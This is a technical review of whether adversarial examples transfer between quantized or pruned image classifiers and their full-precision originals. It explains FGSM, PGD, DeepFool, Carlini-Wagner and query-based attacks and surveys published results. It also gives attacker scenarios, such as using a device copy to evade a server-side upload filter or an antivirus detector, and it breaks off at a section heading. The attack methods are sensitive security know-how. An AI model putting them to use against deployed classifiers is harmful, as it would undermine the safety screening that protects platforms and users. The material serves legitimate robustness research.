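# Do adversarial inputs transfer between quantized or pruned models and their full-precision originals?

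## What are compressed models, adversarial inputs and transfer?

A compressed model is a smaller copy of a trained neural network that does nearly the same job with less memory, time and power. Engineers usually make one by quantization, which stores the network's numbers with fewer bits, or by pruning, which deletes some of those numbers. An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a particular model misclassify it. Other models often misclassify the same input, and researchers call this transfer.

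Transfer between compressed and original models matters when a firm keeps its original model on a server and ships a compressed copy in a device. Consider an image host that screens uploads with a classifier. Outsiders can only send the server a picture and see whether it gets through, but whoever holds the phone or camera containing the copy has, in practice, full access to it. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, first measured how hard the server model is to attack without the copy, as a baseline for judging how much the copy helps. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, an attacker limited to 4,000 queries per image used about 3,047 on average and fooled the server model on only 28% of images. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *To Compress Or Not To Compress*, had earlier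 asked whether a compressed copy helps an attacker fool the original, and also whether inputs made on the original fool the copies.

An attacker who has a device may still find it hard to access the model inside it. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) reports that shipped models contain their architecture and weights, but an attacker cannot reach them directly. Hong and colleagues could download the device model from Google's AutoML service, but its file format does not support computing gradients, the derivatives that most attacks rely on. They had to assume an attacker who rebuilds the network from the file and approximates the gradients.

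### Quantization

A full-precision model keeps its weights (the numbers learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for each input) as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantization replaces each such number x with an integer q:

q = round(x / s) + z

Here s is the scale, the size of one step, and z is the zero-point, the integer that represents exactly zero. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) adds a clamp that keeps q between 0 and 2^b − 1, where b is the number of bits. The network computes s × (q − z) to convert q back to an ordinary number.

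With eight bits, s = 0.01 and z = 100, the 256 levels cover values from −1.00 to 1.55. A weight of 0.237 becomes round(23.7) + 100 = 124, which stands for 0.01 × (124 − 100) = 0.24. The rounding error is 0.003, and within the range it cannot exceed half a step. A weight of 2.0 would need level 300, so the clamp sets it to the highest level, 255, which stands for 1.55 and leaves a clipping error of 0.45. A larger scale reduces clipping but makes every step coarser.

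Four bits give only 16 levels. To cover about the same range, the step has to grow to 0.17, with the zero-point at 6, and the same 0.237 now converts back to 0.17. Nearby values can merge even at eight bits, where 0.237 and 0.242 share level 124 while 0.246 rounds to level 125. Rounding can therefore erase a small change or enlarge it to a full step (a quantization shift).

Firms commonly ship models in 8-bit integer (int8) format. The scheme goes back to *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017), which intended it for phone processors. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) still describes it as the standard for int8 models in ONNX, a file format for exchanging models, and TensorFlow Lite, a toolkit for running them on devices. According to *Rescaling-Aware Training for Efficient Deployment of Deep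 Learning Models on Full-Integer Hardware* (2025), the usual recipe has 8-bit weights, 8-bit activations and 32-bit biases. Some accelerators, including Google's Coral Edge TPU and Qualcomm's Hexagon, run only quantized networks (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, *Breaking TinyML*, 2026).

Formats of one to four bits change a network far more than int8 does. In a one-bit network, each weight and activation is either +1 or −1. Results for "quantized models" are hard to interpret when they mix such networks with int8 ones, so every result should include the bit-width.

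Quantized models differ in which values are rounded as well as in bit-width. Engineers can quantize only the weights, which shrinks the file to a quarter of its size at eight bits but leaves the arithmetic in floating point. They can also quantize the activations, which requires some sample data to find each activation's range and allows integer arithmetic throughout. The choice matters a lot to an attacker. Rounding only the weights gives a slightly different network whose output still varies smoothly with the input. Rounding the activations as well makes the output a step function that is flat almost everywhere, which can make gradients useless for finding adversarial examples even though they exist. This is called gradient masking.

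The choice of scale also affects a quantized model's accuracy. In *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, Krishnamoorthi (2018) tested MobileNet-v1, a small network for phones, on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories. The original network classified 70.9% of test images correctly. Two copies of it with int8 weights and activations scored 70.3% with a separate weight scale for each filter and 0.1% with one weight scale for each layer.

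Quantization methods also differ in when they round. Post-training quantization rounds a finished model without training it further. Quantization-aware training applies rounding while the network trains or retrains, so the weights can adapt. Because the derivative of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere, this training uses a substitute gradient, the straight-through estimator, which treats the step as if it were not there. Nagel and colleagues find post-training quantization good enough for int8 in most cases. Quantization-aware training helps at lower precision. *Neural Network Quantization for Efficient Inference* (2021) puts the lowest workable precision at about four bits without it and one bit with it. Even with quantization-aware training, Krishnamoorthi lost between 2% and 10% of accuracy with 4-bit weights, the most on small networks.

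Post-training quantization leaves each weight within half a quantization step of its original value, unless the weight is clipped. Retraining can move weights further, so a retrained copy probably shares fewer weaknesses with its original. Studies that retrain are not directly comparable with studies that only round.

### Pruning

Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. The engineer picks a threshold α and multiplies each weight by a mask, which is 0 where the weight's absolute value is below α and 1 elsewhere. With α = 0.05, the weights 0.80, −0.03, 0.40 and 0.01 become 0.80, 0, 0.40 and 0. Half of the weights remain nonzero, so the density (the share kept) and the sparsity (the share removed) are both 50%.

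Filter pruning removes whole filters instead of individual weights. A filter in a convolutional network (the usual kind for images) is a small block of weights that scans the picture for one pattern. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, describe methods that do this, for instance by deleting the filters whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values. Removing filters makes the network narrower, whereas magnitude pruning sets individual weights to zero and keeps the network's shape.

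Here too, some studies retrain and others do not. Shumailov and colleagues pruned with dynamic network surgery, which lets a deleted weight return if it grows large again, and retrained for 300 to 350 passes through the data at each density, according to the revised preprint of their study (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2020). Hong and colleagues raised the sparsity in steps of five percentage points and stopped when accuracy had fallen by more than four percentage points, at about 50% sparsity. Their pruned copies needed no further training. Both groups use the term "pruned models", but the retrained models had a long time to move away from their originals.

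### Ways to make an adversarial example

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the field its simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The image is x, its correct label is y, the network's weights are θ, and L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. FGSM uses only that direction and changes every pixel by the same amount, ε. A common setting for colour images is ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

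Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

In each round, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image xᵗ, takes a step of size α (unrelated to the pruning threshold), and applies the projection Π, which pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Hong and colleagues used ten rounds with steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. FGSM takes a single step of size ε. The iterative FGSM in the Shumailov study belongs to the same family. These are all fixed-budget attacks, which raise the loss as much as they can within a set limit and may move the image well past the point where its label changes.

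Minimum-distance attacks look for the smallest change that flips the label. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the source model's decision boundary near the image as flat, takes the shortest step to it, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. Its changes were about a fifth the size of FGSM's, and smaller still on ImageNet.

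The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, has a dial for how far past the boundary to go. It minimizes the squared size of the change plus a constant times

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

where Zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i and t is the wrong class the attacker wants. The inner difference is how far t trails the best of the other classes. At κ = 0 the term stops pushing once t draws level with the leader. At κ = 20 it pushes until t is ahead by 20. Carlini and Wagner tried the dial on two networks that they had each trained on half of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Transfer rose steadily between κ = 0 and κ = 20 and then stayed near 100%. "Carlini-Wagner examples do not transfer" is therefore an incomplete statement without the value of κ.

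Some attacks need no gradients from the model and work from its answers to queries:

- ZOO estimates the gradient by nudging individual pixels and watching the output scores. *ZOO* (2017) presented it as a way to attack without training a substitute model.
- SPSA also estimates the gradient from scores, but shifts all pixels at once in random directions.
- The Square attack tries random square patches and keeps those that help.
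- The Boundary attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong and shrinks the alteration, using nothing but the predicted label.

A universal perturbation is a single change that works on many inputs, so the attacker computes it once and reuses it. Huckelberry and colleagues describe reusable physical attacks, such as a sticker on a number plate that hides a car from a parking-fee camera, or a printed pattern on clothes that defeats person detection. Such attacks suit a target model that runs on millions of identical devices.

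Rounding affects every attack that makes very small changes to an image. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so an attacker who computes in floating point must round the finished image. Carlini and Wagner did this before counting an attack as successful. Hong and colleagues encountered the issue with AutoML, whose cloud models accept only integer images, and concluded that rounding can remove small perturbations. This rounding happens before the image reaches any model and does not depend on how many bits the target model uses.

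### Three scenarios

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an adversarial example on one model, the source, and then tries it on another, the target. A source that stands in for a target the attacker cannot access is called a surrogate. Shumailov and colleagues named three pairings of source and target.

In the *compressed-to-compressed* setting, the attacker makes the adversarial example on a compressed model and uses it on that same model. Zhao and colleagues have in mind people who buy a product and work out how to attack it. This setting involves no transfer, but it measures how well the attack works with full access to the compressed model.

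In full-to-compressed transfer, the attacker has the original model and wants to fool the compressed copy. This situation arises when a firm compresses a public model and builds it into a product. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) describes how Huang and colleagues attacked apps this way by finding the pre-trained model behind an app's own model, making adversarial examples on it and using them on the app.

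*Compressed to full.* The attacker has the compressed copy and wants to fool the hidden original, as in the image host example. Zhao and colleagues give two more cases. Malware might use the compressed detector in an offline antivirus program to find ways to evade the full one. An intelligence agency might buy consumer security cameras to learn how to defeat government products built from the same model. In the second case, an input that fools the original may then also fool other compressed copies of it.

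Commercial tools produce pairs of full-precision and quantized models even when no one sets out to make them. Hong and colleagues tried Amazon's SageMaker Edge and found that its device models were functionally identical to the server models, except for quantization and different software libraries.

### Measuring transfer

Studies usually measure transfer by adversarial accuracy, the share of adversarial examples that the target model still classifies correctly. A low value means the examples transferred well, but readers need two other figures to interpret it.

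One number needed to interpret a target's adversarial accuracy is its clean accuracy, which is its score on the unaltered images. Suppose a heavily pruned target has an adversarial accuracy of 55%. If it scored 92% on clean images, the attack lowered its accuracy by 37 percentage points. If it scored 60%, the attack lowered its accuracy by only 5 points, and pruning had already done most of the damage. Since clean accuracy falls at high sparsity and low bit-width, it is easiest to mistake the effect of compression for the effect of the attack when compression is most severe.

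The other is the attack's success on its own source. If an example never fooled the source, high adversarial accuracy on the target reflects a failed attack rather than a failure to transfer. In figures that Huckelberry and colleagues reproduce from Costa and colleagues, a ZOO attack run directly on a full-precision CIFAR-10 network cut its accuracy from 88.3% to 24.7%. Run directly on the 8-bit version, the attack left accuracy at 87.5%, and the average change to the images was 0.00. Testing those images on the full-precision network would have shown no transfer, but only because the attack had failed on the 8-bit network.

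Hong and colleagues built a correction into their measure, the relative fooling rate:

(clean accuracy − accuracy under transferred attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

All three accuracies are measured on the target. Suppose a server model scores 91% on clean images, 31% on examples made on the device copy and 11% on examples made on the server model itself. Its accuracy falls by 60 points in the first attack and 80 in the second, so the rate is 60/80, or 0.75. A rate of 1 means that examples made on the copy lower the target's accuracy as much as examples made on the target itself. The rate adjusts for the target's clean accuracy and its vulnerability to direct attack. It does not account for success on the source, so a rate near zero can result from an attack that failed even on the copy.

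Separately trained networks also share adversarial examples, so any transfer rate should be compared with the rate between such networks. Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting points and tested whether DeepFool examples made for one network fooled the other. Between two copies of LeNet5, a small digit classifier, 7% of the examples transferred, compared with 60% between two copies of CifarNet trained on CIFAR-10. When Hong and colleagues trained a new ResNet50, a common image network, to attack another ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the relative fooling rate was 0.17 with FGSM and 0.66 with PGD. An attacker with similar training data can reach these rates without buying the device, so the compressed copy helps the attacker only to the extent that its examples transfer at higher rates.

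## Why would an input that fools one version fool the other, and what can stop it?

A compressed copy inherits its weights from the original, so the two networks should respond similarly to a small change in an image. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) worked out in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* how similar the responses have to be for an attack to transfer. Their result covers any source and target, including a model and its compressed copy.

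### The first-order account

Demontis and colleagues measure transfer by the target's loss on the adversarial example. For a small change δ to an image x, that loss is roughly

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · g

where g is the gradient of the target's loss at x. An attacker who has only the source cannot compute g and uses the source's gradient, ĝ, instead. A step of length ε in that direction is δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖, where ‖ĝ‖ is the length of ĝ. Substituting this into the first formula gives

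increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos(angle between ĝ and g)

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An attacker with full access to the target would step along g and raise the loss by ε · ‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the direct attack's loss increase that the transferred attack achieves.

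The approximation holds for small steps, and for larger ones where the loss rises almost linearly. PGD takes many steps, so the two gradients need to agree along its whole path, not just at the starting image.

Swapping source and target leaves the cosine unchanged, so it can't explain why examples might transfer better in one direction than in the other. If they do, the cause must be the size of the target's gradient, how far the image starts from each model's decision boundary, or a source gradient that is useless for attacks.

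Demontis and colleagues tested the account on handwritten eights and nines, Android malware and faces. In the digit experiments, they trained source and target on separate sets of 5,900 images. For each type of model, the more strongly regularized version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. Adversarial examples transferred better when the source's gradients were more closely aligned with the target's. They transferred worse when the source's loss varied a lot with the choice of training data, because the attack could then reach a maximum of the source's loss that the target did not share. A compressed copy should be a better source in this respect, since it comes from the same training run as its original.

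The cosine between two models' gradients needs to be compared with the value expected by chance. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and two random directions in 3,072 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. A cosine of 0.1 is small, but it is more than five times the chance value. A step along a gradient with a cosine of 0.1 has a tenth of the effect of a direct attack, whereas a random step of the same length has about a fiftieth. For the 224 × 224 pixel images common on ImageNet, the chance value is lower still, at about 0.003.

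FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so the surviving fraction is calculated slightly differently for them. It is the total size of the target's gradient entries where the two models' signs agree, minus the total where they disagree, divided by the total for all entries. Sign disagreements at pixels that barely affect the target therefore weaken the attack very little.

### A worked example

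For example, a linear model has four inputs and a single score, and its answer is correct when the score is positive. Its weights are (0.62, −0.31, 0.04, 0.27), and rounding them to the nearest 0.1 gives (0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.3). For the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2), the original's score is 0.198 and the rounded copy's is 0.180. The gradient of a linear score with respect to its inputs is its weights, and the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.997.

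Suppose the attacker has the rounded copy. To lower its score, they subtract ε from the first and fourth inputs, add ε to the second, and leave the third alone because its rounded weight is zero. Both models' scores fall by 1.20 × ε. At ε = 0.16, the copy's score is −0.012 and the original's is +0.006, so the example fails to transfer. At ε = 0.20, the scores are −0.060 and −0.042, so it transfers.

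The gradients were almost perfectly aligned both times, but the margin, or how far the example went past the copy's boundary, changed. The original's score is 0.018 higher than the copy's throughout this attack, so an example fools the original only if it takes the copy's score more than 0.018 below zero.

If the attacker starts from the original instead, the attack also changes the third input, because the original's third weight is 0.04. The original's score falls by 1.24 × ε and the copy's by 1.20 × ε. A step of 0.16 takes the original's score to −0.0004, just past the boundary, and the copy's to −0.012. The attack transfers despite the small margin on the original because rounding happened to lower this input's score, which put the input closer to the copy's boundary.

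Other inputs reverse the pattern. If the fourth input is 0.9 instead of 0.2, the original scores 0.387 and the copy 0.390. A step of 0.32 crafted on the original then lowers the original's score to −0.010 but the copy's only to +0.006, so the attack fails to transfer.

Pruning the smallest weight gives nearly the same results as rounding. The weights become (0.62, −0.31, 0, 0.27) and the starting score is 0.178. Pruning the two smallest weights leaves (0.62, −0.31, 0, 0), which has a score of 0.124 and a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the original weights.

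| Compressed copy | Example made on | Step | Score on original | Score on copy | Transfers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded | Copy | 0.16 | +0.006 | −0.012 | No |
| Rounded | Copy | 0.20 | −0.042 | −0.060 | Yes |
| Rounded | Original | 0.16 | −0.0004 | −0.012 | Yes |
| One weight pruned | Copy | 0.16 | +0.006 | −0.014 | No |
| One weight pruned | Copy | 0.20 | −0.042 | −0.062 | Yes |
| One weight pruned | Original | 0.16 | −0.0004 | −0.014 | Yes |
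| Two weights pruned | Copy | 0.20 | +0.012 | −0.062 | No |
| Two weights pruned | Original | 0.16 | −0.0004 | −0.025 | Yes |

An attack made on the pruned copy doesn't change the third and fourth inputs, because the copy no longer has weights for them. Those inputs still raise the original's score, so the step must exceed 0.213 for the attack to transfer. An attack made on the original also changes inputs that have no effect on the copy, but here the copy was already closer to its decision boundary.

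The steps are large because the model has only four inputs. Zhao and colleagues, following Goodfellow, explain that a change η to the input shifts a layer's output by w · η, which grows with the number of inputs. A sign step of 8/255 shifts the score by 0.04 in this model, but would shift it by about 30 in a model with 3,072 inputs and the same average weight size. A fixed-budget attack can therefore push an image far past the boundary without visibly changing it.

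### Margin and moving boundaries

The margin rule extends to networks with many classes. In the version used in *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiselev, 2026), the quantized model keeps the correct label if quantization changes no class score by more than Δ and the correct class leads by more than 2Δ. By the same inequality, an adversarial example that gives a wrong class a lead of more than 2Δ on the source must also fool the target.

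The kind of attack therefore matters a lot. Demontis and colleagues prefer attacks that use their whole perturbation budget to make the source model as confident as possible in the wrong answer, because these examples are more likely to transfer. DeepFool examples have so little margin that even a small Δ can change the label.

To first order, the boundary between two classes moves by the change in the gap between their scores, divided by the length of that gap's gradient. In the linear example this is 0.018 / 0.745, or about 0.024, while the input lies 0.266 from the original model's boundary. Boundaries move furthest where the gap changes slowly as the input changes, because a small change in score then corresponds to a long distance.

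Decision boundaries can move with little change in clean accuracy. Kiselev rounded the weights of a CIFAR-10 network to six bits without retraining, and repeated the test with three random seeds. Accuracy fell by only 0.29 percentage points, but predictions changed on 5.3% of held-out images and on 24.5% of images close to a boundary. These were ordinary images, but minimum-distance attacks also place their examples close to a boundary.

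If quantization regularly pushed boundaries away from the data, examples made on the original would tend to fall short on the copy, while examples made on the copy would overshoot on the original. Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, give a geometric argument for such a shift. They assume that finer weights let a network cut its input space into smaller regions. In their model, the average distance from a data point to the boundary is about

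1 / (2^(q + 1/2) · n^(3/2))

for q weight bits and n inputs, so each extra bit halves it. They also trained small MNIST networks, with 100 hidden neurons, at one to ten weight bits. Under FGSM steps smaller than about 0.01, more bits gave higher accuracy. Under larger steps, fewer bits did.

*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) reports the opposite result for deeper networks. Under FGSM at 8/255, a full-precision Wide ResNet, a 28-layer image network, kept 39.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a version with 5-bit activations kept 30.2%. Their clean accuracy was almost the same (94.8% and 94.7%). Gorsline's experiments rounded only weights, in shallow networks, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they rule out a general claim that quantization moves boundaries outward.

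*David and Goliath* (2024), which provided the ZOO figures in the previous section, does make that claim for small int8 models. Part of its case is that many DeepFool examples made on the full-precision network fail on the int8 copy. This is weak evidence because DeepFool examples lie so close to the full-precision network's decision boundary that many would fail on any copy whose boundary had shifted, even if the average distance to the boundary stayed the same.

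### What rounding does to a perturbation

In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) proposed two explanations, which they called quantization shift and gradient misalignment, for the poor transfer they found between full-precision networks and networks quantized to one to four bits.

In their account, quantization shift hinders transfer because the target model rounds a clean value and its adversarial counterpart to the same level. But rounding can also enlarge a small change to a full quantization step, as the previous section showed.

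If a layer rounds activations to the nearest 0.1 and the clean values are spread evenly between the levels, a change of 0.02 disappears four times out of five and becomes 0.1 the fifth time, so the average change is still 0.02. Rounding therefore makes the perturbation's effect erratic but does not necessarily weaken it, and a layer that adds up thousands of activations should average out much of the noise. The shift from rounding does the most harm to examples with little margin.

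Rounded weights have a similar effect. In the linear example, the third weight rounds to zero, so changing the third input doesn't affect the copy. The fourth weight rounds up from 0.27 to 0.3, so changing the fourth input affects the copy more than it affects the original.

Whether rounding removes a perturbation depends on the perturbation's size relative to the step between levels. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the target rounds them to eight bits, a change of 8/255 moves a pixel by eight levels. At four bits the levels are 17/255 apart, so the same change is less than half a step. DeepFool's changes are much smaller. On CIFAR-10 they had an average length of 0.08 in *David and Goliath*, or about 0.0014 per pixel value, which is roughly a third of an 8-bit step. Rounding the image to eight bits can erase much of a perturbation that small.

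The shift was visible in the same study's results on CIFAR-10 and a four-class coffee dataset. As the perturbation budget for PGD examples made on the full-precision network grew, the accuracy of that network and its 16-bit copy fell smoothly, but the 8-bit copy's accuracy fell in steps, staying level until the perturbation passed a threshold.

Gradient misalignment means that the two networks' gradients point in different directions, which lowers the cosine in the first-order formula. Bernhard and colleagues measured cosines close to zero on CIFAR-10. A cosine may be low because the networks really respond differently to the input, or because the measured gradient is wrong, since a quantized network's gradient usually comes from the straight-through estimator.

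Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantization Aware Attack*, attribute the gradient misalignment to the estimator. The estimator cannot be the whole explanation for poor transfer, since Bernhard's group also saw poor transfer with SPSA, which does not need it. It also cannot weaken an attack made on the full-precision model, because the attacker has exact gradients there. An error in the target's estimated gradient would then distort the measured cosine similarity but would not change the adversarial example.

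The first-order formula can also mislead when the target rounds its activations. The target's true gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so the formula, taken literally, implies that no small attack can work. Whether a transferred example succeeds depends on how much the target's output changes over the whole perturbation, which may cross many rounding steps.

### Clipping and growth through the layers

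Quantization also cuts off large values. Zhao and colleagues used fixed-point numbers, which use some bits for the integer part and the rest for the fraction. Their 8-bit format had two integer bits and their 4-bit format only one, so the 4-bit networks could represent a much smaller range of values.

Clipping a copy's weights distorts how much each input appears to matter to the original. Suppose the original has weights of 1.2 and 3.0 and the copy clips both to 1. An attack that follows the copy's gradient changes the two inputs equally, although the second matters two and a half times as much to the original. The cosine similarity between the two pairs of weights is 0.92. In a single layer, this should not affect a sign attack such as FGSM, because clipping preserves the weights' signs. In a deep network, the combined effect of many clipped weights can also change the signs of the overall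 gradient.

Clipping activations limits how far an attacker can raise any one neuron's output. An adversarial example made on the original might work by raising an activation from 2 to 6, but a compressed copy that clips at 1 outputs 1 in both cases, so the effect is lost. An attack made on the copy gains nothing from neurons at their limit and has to work through others, which the original also has. Clipping should therefore hinder transfer from the original to the compressed copy more than the reverse.

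Zhao and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer of their 4-bit networks mainly to the lost integer bits. Their design does not isolate that cause, because the number of fractional bits also fell from six to three. Int8 formats with a well-chosen scale clip values less.

Depth changes the size of all these effects. Lin and colleagues ran 128 clean CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial versions through a Wide ResNet and compared the activations after the first layer. Rounding to three bits narrowed the gap between clean and adversarial activations when the perturbation budget was small, but widened it once the budget passed about 3/255. In another network, VGG-16, the gap grew from layer to layer, an effect they call error amplification, and it grew faster with fewer bits.

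Each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs by up to some factor, called its Lipschitz constant, and these factors multiply across layers. If each of 28 layers had a factor of 1.2, a difference could grow by up to 1.2²⁸, or about 165 times. Real perturbations usually grow less than this limit. But a change that starts out smaller than a rounding step can easily exceed one a few layers later, and then rounding enlarges it instead of removing it.

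Growth helps a perturbation transfer by helping it survive the rounding in later layers. But it can also magnify the small rounding errors that separate the copy from its original. Their final scores then drift apart, so an attacker needs a larger margin.

### Rounding or retraining?

In many experiments, researchers round a network's weights, retrain it, and then attribute the whole change in transfer to rounding. Retraining can move the weights much further than rounding does, so the two effects need to be separated.

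In the linear example, rounding alone moves each weight by at most 0.05, so for inputs between 0 and 1 it can change the score by at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. Any adversarial input that pushes the score more than 0.2 past the copy's boundary is therefore certain to fool the original too. Retraining the copy removes this guarantee because it can move the weights further. The third weight, 0.04 in the original, could settle at −0.1 in the copy, and increasing the third input would then raise the original's score but lower the copy's.

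Bernhard and colleagues' evidence for their two proposed mechanisms comes from networks trained with rounding, so the near-zero cosine similarities they found reflect the combined effect of low precision and separate training. Zhao and colleagues also retrained their quantized networks at every bit-width. *David and Goliath* rounded trained networks without retraining them, so its findings bear more directly on the effect of rounding.

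Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, compared the two treatments side by side. Their models classify imagined movements from brain-wave recordings (EEG) of nine people. From each full-precision network they made one int8 copy by rounding alone and another by rounding and then fine-tuning. They measured transfer with the same ratio as Hong's relative fooling rate, on which 1 matches a direct attack. For EEGNet, a small convolutional network, under PGD:

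| Int8 copy | Original to copy | Copy to original |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded only | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| Rounded and fine-tuned | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Neither rounding nor fine-tuning made a noticeable difference, and the gradients of both copies stayed almost parallel to the original's. Quantization-aware training at eight bits can leave a network close to its original, at least when it starts from the original's weights. The networks were small, with a clean accuracy of only about 57% on four classes, and the int8 arithmetic was simulated.

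Pruning half the weights and then fine-tuning lowered the ratios to 0.963 and 0.928. Rehman and Shafique did not test a pruned copy without fine-tuning, so the drop could come from either step. Fine-tuning may have some effect, since *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that networks fine-tuned after pruning lost robustness much faster than ordinary accuracy, and treats fine-tuning itself as a source of vulnerability. That result is about robustness to direct attacks, but a target that is easier to fool directly may also be easier to fool with transferred examples.

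Adversarial examples made on a full-precision model can fool a retrained, very low-precision copy only slightly more often than they fool a separately trained network. Yang and colleagues made examples on a full-precision ResNet-18 for ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The examples fooled an 8-bit ResNet-18 99.0% of the time, a 2-bit ResNet-18 85.4% of the time, and a separately trained, full-precision ResNet-34 83.3% of the time. The quantized models came from quantization-aware training, so the figures don't separate the effect of rounding from the effect of retraining in the drop at two bits. Separating them would require retraining the original for just as long at full precision and measuring how often the examples fool that copy.

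## Does transfer survive pruning, and in which direction?

Adversarial examples usually transfer between a pruned network and its original in both directions, as long as the pruned network still classifies clean images well. More studies have tested transfer from the original to the pruned network than the reverse. Most of the studies used small image classifiers and retrained the network after pruning.

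### Transfer at different densities

Zhao and colleagues measured transfer in both directions over a wide range of densities. They pruned LeNet5, which has 431,000 weights and 99.36% accuracy on MNIST, and CifarNet, which has 1.3 million weights and 85.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The pruning method, dynamic network surgery, uses two thresholds. It deletes a weight that falls below the lower one and restores a deleted weight that rises above the upper one. A weight between the two keeps its current status. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10, a weight that shrinks from 0.08 to 0.04 is deleted. It stays deleted if it recovers to 0.08, but is restored if it reaches 0.11. The method kept deleting and restoring weights throughout the long retraining.

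They used three attacks: iterative FGSM, DeepFool and iterative FGM, which steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign. Iterative FGM takes short steps where the gradient is small, as it often is on a network as accurate as LeNet5, so it needed a step multiplier of 10 there, compared with 0.02 on CifarNet.

Zhao and colleagues chose these attacks because they transfer poorly, so the results should be a lower bound on transfer, but this is doubtful for iterative FGSM. They describe keeping each image within 0.02 of the previous round's image rather than the original. If that description is literal, twelve rounds could change a pixel by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than seven times the common limit of 8/255.

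At moderate densities, adversarial examples made on either the pruned or the original network fooled the other. Near zero density, the two directions differed, and examples made on the pruned networks no longer fooled the original under any of the three attacks. Those networks had also lost much of their clean accuracy, so a firm would be unlikely to ship them.

In the other direction, as density fell, the pruned network's accuracy on the original's adversarial examples rose slightly, peaked around the density where clean accuracy starts to fall, and then dropped sharply. Clean accuracy was falling too, so the drop does not show better transfer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that pruning up to the peak removes local quirks of the original's loss that its adversarial examples exploit. Long retraining could have the same effect.

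In the DeepFool controls given earlier, only 7% of adversarial examples transferred between separately trained copies of LeNet5, so substantial transfer between LeNet5 and its pruned copy must come mostly from their shared origin. The control rate for CifarNet was 60%, so a pruned CifarNet gives an attacker much less of an advantage over a separately trained copy.

### Do very sparse sources still work?

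The answer differs between versions of the Cambridge study. In the September 2018 abstract, Zhao and colleagues wrote that examples from heavily pruned models remain effective on uncompressed ones. In the 2019 conference version, they described examples at high sparsity as marginally less transferable, and reported as a finding that examples from extremely sparse models no longer work on the original. In the conclusion of the April 2020 version, they again wrote that heavily pruned models produce effective attacks on the original.

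The sentence in the 2020 conclusion is left over from the anonymous first draft, where it appears almost word for word. That draft was inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues wrote in its summary that the original becomes easier to attack from a low-density copy, but they had reported in the preceding text that iterative FGSM and iterative FGM transferred worse from low-density copies.

The caption of the pruning plot and the accompanying text disagree about which direction of transfer the red and cyan curves each show. Near zero density, the red curve rises while the pruned network's clean accuracy collapses. A network that is losing the ability to classify clean images should not be getting better at classifying adversarial ones, so the red curve must show the original's accuracy on examples made on the pruned network. The text is therefore correct, and examples from the sparsest networks did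 fail on the original.

The claims are compatible if "heavily pruned" includes networks that have lost most of their weights but still classify well. An attacker who buys a working product will have a network of this kind.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to extremely sparse networks having very different internal features from the original. One simpler possibility is that the attacks were too weak. In the first draft of their paper, they found that iterative FGSM changed images less on sparser networks, and that attacks on pruned networks needed larger steps to succeed. They later adjusted the settings for each network and attack, but not for each density.

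The other possibility is that an inaccurate classifier is a poor source of adversarial inputs. If the source already misclassifies an image, there is no correct prediction for DeepFool to change, so it may leave the image alone or even push it towards the right class. For example, if a pruned CifarNet classified only 40% of clean images correctly, this would apply to the other 60%, and the original would get most of those right whatever weaknesses the two networks shared.

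### Examples made on the original

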